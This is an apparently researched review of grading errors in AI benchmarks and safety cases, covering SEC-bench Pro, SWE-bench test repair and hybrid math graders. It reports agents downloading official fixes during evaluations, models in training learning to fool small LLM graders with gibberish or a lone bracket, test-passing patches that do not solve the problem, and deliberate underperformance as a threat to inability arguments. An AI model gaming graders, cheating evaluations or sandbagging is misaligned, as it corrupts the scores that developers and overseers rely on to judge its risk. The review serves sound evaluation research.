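Agents can also look up the answer. In an early run of SEC-bench Pro with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. The logs show that agents opened or downloaded official fixes, and in one task GPT-5.4 downloaded the original program that triggers the bug. In the final offline run, GPT-5.5 solved 106 tasks. The researchers had also changed the grading, so the drop isn't a precise measure of cheating. For example, the earlier grader ran every solution with administrator rights, even for bugs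 that an ordinary user can trigger. Of GPT-5.5's 73 successes on those bugs, 49 failed without administrator rights.

In the SEC-bench Pro comparison, the before-and-after rule rejected 204 valid solutions and accepted 29 wrong ones. The original CVE-Bench seems to have erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions. A false acceptance might lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, while a false rejection might lead it to release a dangerous one.

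### The inability argument, step by step

An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument but doesn't claim it would be sound. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues built on earlier work by Clymer and colleagues to develop a detailed version for cyberattacks. They wrote that developers at the time largely relied on inability arguments, explicitly or not.

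In simplified form, the argument has five steps:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways for the model to enable serious harm. For example, it might help a technical person without security training to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a junior security specialist.
2. The developer chooses test tasks that represent this ability, such as capture-the-flag tasks, and sets a threshold based on how well people at different skill levels perform.
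3. The model scores below the threshold.
4. The developer concludes that the model can't do the test tasks well enough to reach the threshold.
5. The developer concludes that the model can't provide the dangerous help, so the risk is acceptable.

False rejections break step 4. The score really is below the threshold, but the model solved more tasks than the score shows.

The template suggests independent reviews or further analysis to rule out serious errors in how evaluators ran or interpreted the tests. Those errors could include false rejections, but the template doesn't explain how a reviewer would find one. It examines two other causes of low scores in much more detail: evaluators may put too little effort into bringing out the model's full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform.

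Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks in SEC-bench Pro, but solved about 73% of the tasks it finished within the 90-minute limit. The tasks it finished may have been easier, but more time would probably have raised its score even if the grader made no errors.

Goemans and colleagues chose capture-the-flag tasks partly because they are easy to grade, and graders should rarely reject complete, correct solutions to them. Partial progress affects step 5 instead, because a model that can do everything except the last step might still be dangerous if used by someone who can do that step.

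### A score just below a threshold

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 35% of the tasks in SEC-bench Pro (121 of 344). The developer tests GPT-5.5 with the before-and-after rule, gets a score of 110 tasks (32.0%), and concludes that the model lacks the ability.

Of those 110 solutions, 102 are valid and 8 are wrong. The rule also rejected 99 valid solutions, so the model solved 201 tasks, or 58.4%. If the rule had accepted 19 of those 99, the number of valid solutions it accepted would have reached the threshold. The threshold in this example is invented, but the other numbers come from Lee and colleagues. They also report that OpenAI has used the benchmark to evaluate its newest models.

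### Replies to the objection

A developer could allow a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds in case attackers find better ways to use a model than the evaluators did, and a margin can also cover grading errors. But the margin may have to be large. The rule accepted 51% of GPT-5.5's valid solutions, so if it accepted no invalid ones, the model's score would have to be below 18% to show that its true rate was below 35%. A margin based on another model could be wrong, since the rule accepted 62% of Opus 4.6's valid solutions, which would suggest a limit of 22%.

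For memory errors, crashes can set an upper limit on the number of valid solutions without an estimate of recall. An input that never crashes the vulnerable program can't have triggered the error, so the limit is the number of tasks in which at least one input crashed it. This assumes that the test environment works and the sanitizer can detect the error. For GPT-5.5 the limit is 242 of 344 tasks, or 70%, which is too high to support a claim of inability at the 35% threshold. For the three open-weight models it is at most 17 tasks, or 4.9%, so their low scores are good evidence that they couldn't do these tasks under the test conditions, however strict the rest of the rule was.

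Using several evaluations helps if they don't share faults. Lee and colleagues write that existing benchmarks typically use the before-and-after rule, so low scores on two of them could have the same cause. ExploitGym takes some tasks from CyberGym but requires a flag, so it is a more useful check on the crash rule than another benchmark with the same grader would be.

Question-and-answer tests avoid crash rules, but their answer keys can be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 238 wrong keys among roughly 1,000 cybersecurity questions. The researchers selected these questions because at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, so the error rate for all questions is probably much lower.

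Expert red-teaming, in which security specialists try to do harm with the model's help, can find abilities that a fixed grader misses. During the SEC-bench Pro runs, a model produced an input that exposed an unknown vulnerability in V8. The researchers developed it into a working exploit, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty. A benchmark that accepts only a specific known vulnerability has to count such an input as a failure, but an expert would recognise its value. A red team that finds nothing still hasn't shown that the model lacks the ability, because other specialists, or the same ones with more time, might find it.

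The most direct reply is to read the failed runs. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving independent reviewers the transcripts of individual runs. Reviewers needn't read every transcript, at least for memory errors. The judge in SEC-bench Pro rejected 3,486 inputs, but only 132 had crashed the vulnerable program. The researchers inspected those 132 and found 13 valid solutions.

Reading failed runs can correct a grader's mistakes, but it can't show what the model would have achieved with more time or better tools. So a developer who wants to claim that a model lacks an ability has to check the grader and make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities.

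### Inability arguments after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI planned to use SWE-bench Verified scores in its Preparedness Framework, which also assigns models a level for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, the level above High, so it can no longer make an inability argument for its flagship model in this category.

The case for releasing Astra depends on safeguards instead. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

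OpenAI had also taken precautions before it was sure of the model's level. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach Critical, and that it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. Under this approach, evaluators have to show that a low score is reliable before it can justify fewer precautions.

Inability arguments can still work for weaker models, such as the three open-weight models that solved less than 4% of SEC-bench Pro. They are especially important for open-weight releases, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. As Goemans and colleagues note, a developer can't effectively take such a model offline after release, so it couldn't undo a release based on a falsely low score. Open-weight models are also improving quickly. The best models solved about 20% of CyberGym's tasks in the original 2025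 paper, and GLM-5.3 has since scored 85.3%.

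## Ways to find and reduce false rejections, and what they cost

Researchers have usually found false rejections by paying experts to read failed responses one at a time. For coding benchmarks, they have now automated much of this work. They either loosen suspicious tests and rerun the patches that failed them, or write new correct patches and check whether the tests reject them.

### Loosening tests and re-grading failed patches

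Aggarwal and Hu used two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which read each task's description and tests. Each model lists everything the tests require and marks each requirement as stated in the description, settled by convention, or left open. For every open requirement, the model must describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. On 206 tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be fair or unfair, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair ones. Requiring both models to agree kept false flags to 4% of the fair tasks, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol alone.

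A flag is only a prediction that some correct patch would fail. To test it, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the tests of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model saw the description, the tests, the reference patch and the judges' objections, but none of the patches awaiting a new grade. It could loosen only requirements that the description leaves open, and it could decline if it thought the tests were fair. The researchers then ran the edited tests and used them only if they met three conditions:

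- At least one test of the fix still failed on the unrepaired code.
- The reference patch passed.
- Patches from other systems that had passed the original tests still passed.

Finally, Aggarwal and Hu re-ran failed patches from the 30 best systems on the leaderboard. They left out any patch that had broken another part of the project, which left 2,186 candidates on 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. Of these, 1,331 passed the looser tests. They call such a change of verdict a flip.

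### What the flip rates measure

The study reports two flip rates for each condition, and they have different denominators.

| Tasks and instructions | Tasks with usable looser tests | Flips among all candidates | Flips among re-graded patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the judges' objections | 93 of 108 | 61% | 72% |
| Flagged, without the objections | 82 of 108 | 49% | 64% |
| Not flagged, loosening compulsory | 76 of 79 | 29% | 32% |
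| Not flagged, loosening optional | 0 of 79 | 0% | None re-graded |

The last column excludes patches on tasks where the model produced no usable looser tests. The 1,331 flips are 72% of the roughly 1,845 re-graded patches, but 61% of all 2,186 candidates. The 61% is the safer figure for flagged tasks as a whole, because it counts every patch on the 15 excluded tasks as a fair rejection. The 64% comes from the same flagged tasks when the model had to find the problem without the judges' help.

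The 32% comes from a control condition. Any weaker test lets more patches through, including wrong ones, so a high flip rate doesn't by itself show that the original test was unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, told the model that the tests were fine, and required it to loosen one requirement anyway. Of the 417 candidate patches on these tasks, 120 flipped, 96 of them on five tasks. They read a few of the flipped patches on each of the five. In four of the tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

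The flagged tasks had about twice the control's flip rate (61% versus 29%), which is good evidence that their tests reject many correct patches. The difference between the two rates isn't the share of correct patches, though, because loosening may let through more wrong patches on one group of tasks than on the other. The difference is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 14 to 50 points. The gap was wider on tasks that none of the 30 systems had solved, where 73% of re-graded patches flipped in the flagged group and 0 of 30 flipped in the control group.

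When loosening was optional, the model loosened none of the 79 control tasks but 82 of the flagged ones. This confirmation of the flags is only partly independent, because the same model was also one of the two judges.

If every flipped patch counted as correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. One system based on GPT-5.2 would rise from 23rd to 14th. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits because they read only a few of the flipped patches, and some of the rest may be wrong.

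Judging 1,343 tasks cost $94 in model fees, or about 7 cents per task, and loosening the flagged tests cost another $7. Running the tests takes additional computing time.

### Writing a correct patch to test the tests

Re-grading requires failed patches, which a new benchmark doesn't have. Liu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, write the patches instead. For each training task, the model received the description, the reference patch, the tests and a command line. It wrote correct fixes that were built differently from the reference, and wrong fixes that looked plausible. It then scored them with the same program that would later grade the models in training. The tests were too strict if a correct fix scored zero, and too loose if a wrong fix passed. The researchers' estimate that 17.6% of the tasks reject a correct fix comes from this method.

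A correct patch that fails is stronger evidence of an unfair test than a judge's prediction. But the model still decided which of its patches were correct, and the researchers relied on the model's own account of what it ran. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the tests are fair, since the model may have missed a correct alternative that would fail.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the selection was useful by training one model on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit and another on 7,500 that had failed it. The model trained on the approved tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison. The difference in scores doesn't measure the harm from false rejections alone, because loose tests were the most common reason for failing the audit.

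### Better normalization and more reference answers

The cheapest repair for math benchmarks is a better rule-based grader. In tests by Huang and colleagues, switching from VERL's string matching to Math-Verify would have halved the false rejections without using a language model. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that changing only how the answer is extracted can shift scores on the MATH collection by up to 10 points. Whenever developers change a rule, they can check for new mistakes by re-running the grader on a set of answer pairs constructed to be equivalent, like Xin's.

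The main drawbacks of rules are the programming time they take and the risk that a rule will erase a real difference, as deleting units does. Rules also can't cover answers in ordinary language, so adding more eventually stops helping.

Storing several reference answers helps when a question has only a few acceptable ones, such as the long and short names of a country, but no list can include every expression equal to one half. There is little evidence on how much it helps. Gupta and Joshi mention that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly in a training method called VeriFree. But VeriFree rewards a model for the probability it assigns to the reference answer and doesn't check responses, so the result may not apply to exact match.

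In coding, extra correct solutions can show whether a task's tests reject correct code. Yu and colleagues used this check when they wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. A language model produced variants of the reference patch, and three models voted on whether each variant still behaved the same way. If a test rejected a variant judged equivalent, another model had to loosen the test. The whole strengthening procedure cost $4.98 for each task whose tests it improved.

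### Stating what the tests require

Liu and colleagues used a model to repair 1,233 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. The added text could state what the program had to do but not how, and it couldn't name internal functions from the reference patch. The model also had to judge the tests fair before considering a rewrite. Without that rule, it could have made any unfair test look fair by copying the test's requirements into the description.

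No one has measured how much this helps. Aggarwal and Hu propose telling systems what the flagged tests expect and counting how many more tasks they solve, but they leave the experiment to future work. This may help only partly, since the two judges flagged many tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, whose descriptions already include such details.

In mathematics, the equivalent fix is a prompt that specifies a boxed answer, a unit or a number of decimal places. Evaluators can add this with almost no effort, but the score then depends partly on whether the model follows the format. Gupta and Joshi report that models in training learned to put answers in a box because Math-Verify would then accept them, so a model trained with the same grader used in an evaluation may score higher without being better at mathematics.

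### Testing behaviour instead of code

A behaviour-based test checks something a user could observe, such as the printed help text, and ignores how the code produces it. Tests written for a benchmark may do this better than tests inherited from a project. For *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems write tests, a language model scored existing tests from 0 to 100. It considered how well they avoided implementation details, how relevant they were to the issue, how strong their checks were, and whether they failed on the unrepaired program. In SWE-Bench Pro, which takes its tests from existing projects, the tests for 461 of 731 tasks (63%) scored at least 80, compared with 110 of 113 (97%) in DeepSWE, whose tasks Datacurve commissioned. Because the score combines four criteria, the gap can't be attributed to implementation details alone.

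Writing new tests takes a lot of work, and a grader that checks only behaviour can still accept wrong answers. *RoboBugBench* (2026) grades repairs to robot software by running the repaired system in a physics simulation. It still accepted wrong patches, and it did worse than test-based benchmarks on the same check for wrongly accepted patches.

### Human repair and human grading

Maintainers can combine all these repairs, but doing so takes a lot of time. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on its second version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. That is about 50 minutes for each affected task.

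Liu and colleagues tested four models on both versions, two before training and two after.

| Model | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 39.6% | 70.2% |

The scores rose by 13 to 31 points. The gap between the two trained models also grew, from 1.3 points on the first version to 10.5 on the second. Unfair tests would narrow the gap on the first version, because a better model can't gain anything on a task whose tests reject its correct patches.

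Fairer tests may not explain all of the increase. The maintainers may have removed tasks that were hard as well as faulty, and some of the new passes may be wrong. Rajan found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the second version accepted patches that a language model had written to pass the tests without solving the problem.

Having people grade every response is practical only for small or important evaluations. At 27 minutes per patch, the pace of OpenAI's 2024 review, one reviewer would need 45 hours to read 100 failed patches. Math answers take far less time because the reviewer only has to compare two expressions. In both cases, people are most useful when they check a sample of an automatic grader's verdicts.

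### Letting a model reconsider rejections

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that rules miss, but it also accepts more wrong answers than they do. Huang and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid grader, which applies the rules to every answer first and uses the model to check only the answers that fail.

Let R and F be the recall and false-acceptance rate of the rules. Let r be the share of wrongly rejected answers that the model rescues, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The hybrid's rates are:

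recall = R + (1 − R)·r

false-acceptance rate = F + (1 − F)·f

The model can only add acceptances, so the hybrid's recall is never lower than that of the rules, and neither is its false-acceptance rate.

Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejects about 7 of every 100 correct answers. The small model in the hybrid, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered 49% of such answers on average, or between 3 and 4 of the 7. Of all the rejected answers it accepted, 68% were correct, so it would also have accepted 1 or 2 wrong ones. The researchers measured a gain of about 3 points in recall for the hybrid, with precision still above 98%.

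This small gain in recall had a larger effect on training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If the model writes eight answers and the grader rejects them all, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if some answers were correct. If all eight are correct but the grader accepts only one, training favours that answer's form and discourages the other seven.

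Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on the same problems, once with Math-Verify alone and once with the hybrid grader. The model's best average over six math benchmarks was 55.0 with Math-Verify and 57.3 with the hybrid, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where Math-Verify's recall is much lower, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

Xu and colleagues built a similar system called TinyV, which consults a small model only when the PRIME grader rejects an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV raised the average score after training from 51.82 to 54.46 and added 6% to the time per step. Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 10% on HardVerify-Math, their own set of problems whose answers are hard to check. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

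Training with a more accurate grader doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi also describe xVerify, a model trained to grade answers. It classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the resulting model by only 0.8 points.

### Graders that meaningless text can fool

Huang and colleagues tried to improve their hybrid by training its small model to grade. On a fixed set of answers, the fine-tuned version recovered 62% of the wrongly rejected ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But it failed when used in reinforcement learning. After about 450 rounds, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which judged the same answers as a check, marked fewer of them correct. The model being trained had learned to get credit by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its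 best average score was 55.6, hardly better than with the rules alone.

The researchers then tested various graders with deliberately meaningless or misleading answers. The table shows the share that each grader accepted.

| Grader | Empty symbols | Misleading opening phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to grade | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.3% |
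| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The small grader was already easy to fool before fine-tuning, but nothing went wrong when the researchers used it to train another model. They suggest that the model being trained was too weak to discover how to fool it. Larger graders did better on average, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 37.8% of responses in another category, which gave an explanation instead of an answer.

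xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the graders that proved easiest to fool write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think that misleading text can steer this reasoning. When they used xVerify in training, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout. They recommend rules wherever the rules have both high precision and high recall, a hybrid elsewhere, and a model that gives direct verdicts if the hybrid is for training.

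Benchmarks are less exposed to this problem because the model being tested doesn't normally get repeated chances to learn what the grader accepts. But a model trained with a similar grader could use what it learned in training to fool the benchmark's grader, so an evaluator who uses a model as a grader should check whether that grader accepts an empty answer or a single bracket.

False acceptances can also do more damage in training than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which random errors make the speed of learning proportional to R − F, the same factor that shrinks the difference between two models' scores. In the accompanying coding experiment, where graders with errors had an R − F of 0.3, a model trained with mostly false rejections scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for a model trained without errors. A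 developer who removes false rejections but adds false acceptances at the same rate could therefore end up with a worse model.

### How stronger tests bring back false rejections

Repairing loose tests in coding benchmarks involves the same trade-off, and the benefit can be large. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests of 4,889 training tasks and required every new check to follow from the description or from the program's public behaviour. A model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while one trained on the same tasks with the original tests scored no higher than 55.5% in its first 350.

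But new tests can copy details of the reference patch. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues had a language model find hard-coded messages and similar details in the first set of new tests and rewrite them in more general terms. They later used the equivalent variants of the reference patch to find other strict checks, but still had to correct the tests for 53 tasks by hand.

Rajan's results show why someone has to run model-written tests before relying on them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to catch patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified without behaving like the reference patch, and 61.9% of these tests failed on the reference patch. The share that demanded too much may be lower, because a test can also fail when it contains a programming error, and Rajan cites research in which such errors caused most failures of model-written tests. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that adopted these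 tests unchecked would have rejected correct patches.

Rajan's remedy is to run every new test on the reference patch and discard the test if the patch fails it. A language model then judged whether the remaining tests caught the wrong patches. When Rajan ran the tests, the model proved wrong in 16 of the 42 cases where the result was conclusive. Gupta and Joshi report that this procedure repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. But in the current version of Rajan's paper, the model judged seven tasks to be repaired, and running the tests confirmed only one.

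The new tests also need to accept correct patches other than the reference, or they will be too strict. Aggarwal and Hu required this of their looser tests. Such tests are hard to write automatically. Rajan cites a result from *SWEPatchTest* that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

### What a benchmark report should state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for studies that use automatic graders in training, and most of it applies to benchmarks too. Like Xin, they want a report to name the grader, its version and its extraction settings. For a coding benchmark, the equivalent details are the version of the tests, the environment they ran in, and any tasks the evaluator left out. The report should also give the number of responses that received no verdict because the grader crashed or couldn't read them.

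Gupta and Joshi also want false acceptances and false rejections reported separately, with a margin of error, and measured on the outputs of the model being evaluated. An evaluator can estimate both rates by having people read separate random samples of accepted and rejected responses. Suppose a grader accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, and reviewers read 100 from each group.

| Grader's verdict | Responses | Errors in a sample of 100 | Estimated errors in total |
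|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 2 wrong responses | 12 |
| Rejected | 400 | 15 correct responses | 60 |

The model gave about 588 + 60 = 648 correct responses, so its success rate is 64.8%, plus or minus about 3 points, instead of the reported 60%. The grader's recall is 588 / 648, or 91%, and its false-acceptance rate is 12 / 352, or 3.4%. This check might take a day or two for short math answers, but for code it would take 90 hours, at 27 minutes per response.

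Reviewers should report how they chose the failures they read, because only a random sample supports an estimate like this one. Searching for suspicious cases still finds faulty tests faster. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, 90% of failed patches on flagged tasks had broken nothing else in the project, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged, so failed patches that break nothing else are a sensible place to start.

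Publishing the responses and verdicts lets others repeat the review, as Aggarwal and Hu did with patches that other teams had released. An evaluator who can read only one of the two samples should read the accepted responses if the claim is that a model can do something, and the rejected ones if the claim is that it can't, because errors there would most weaken the claim.
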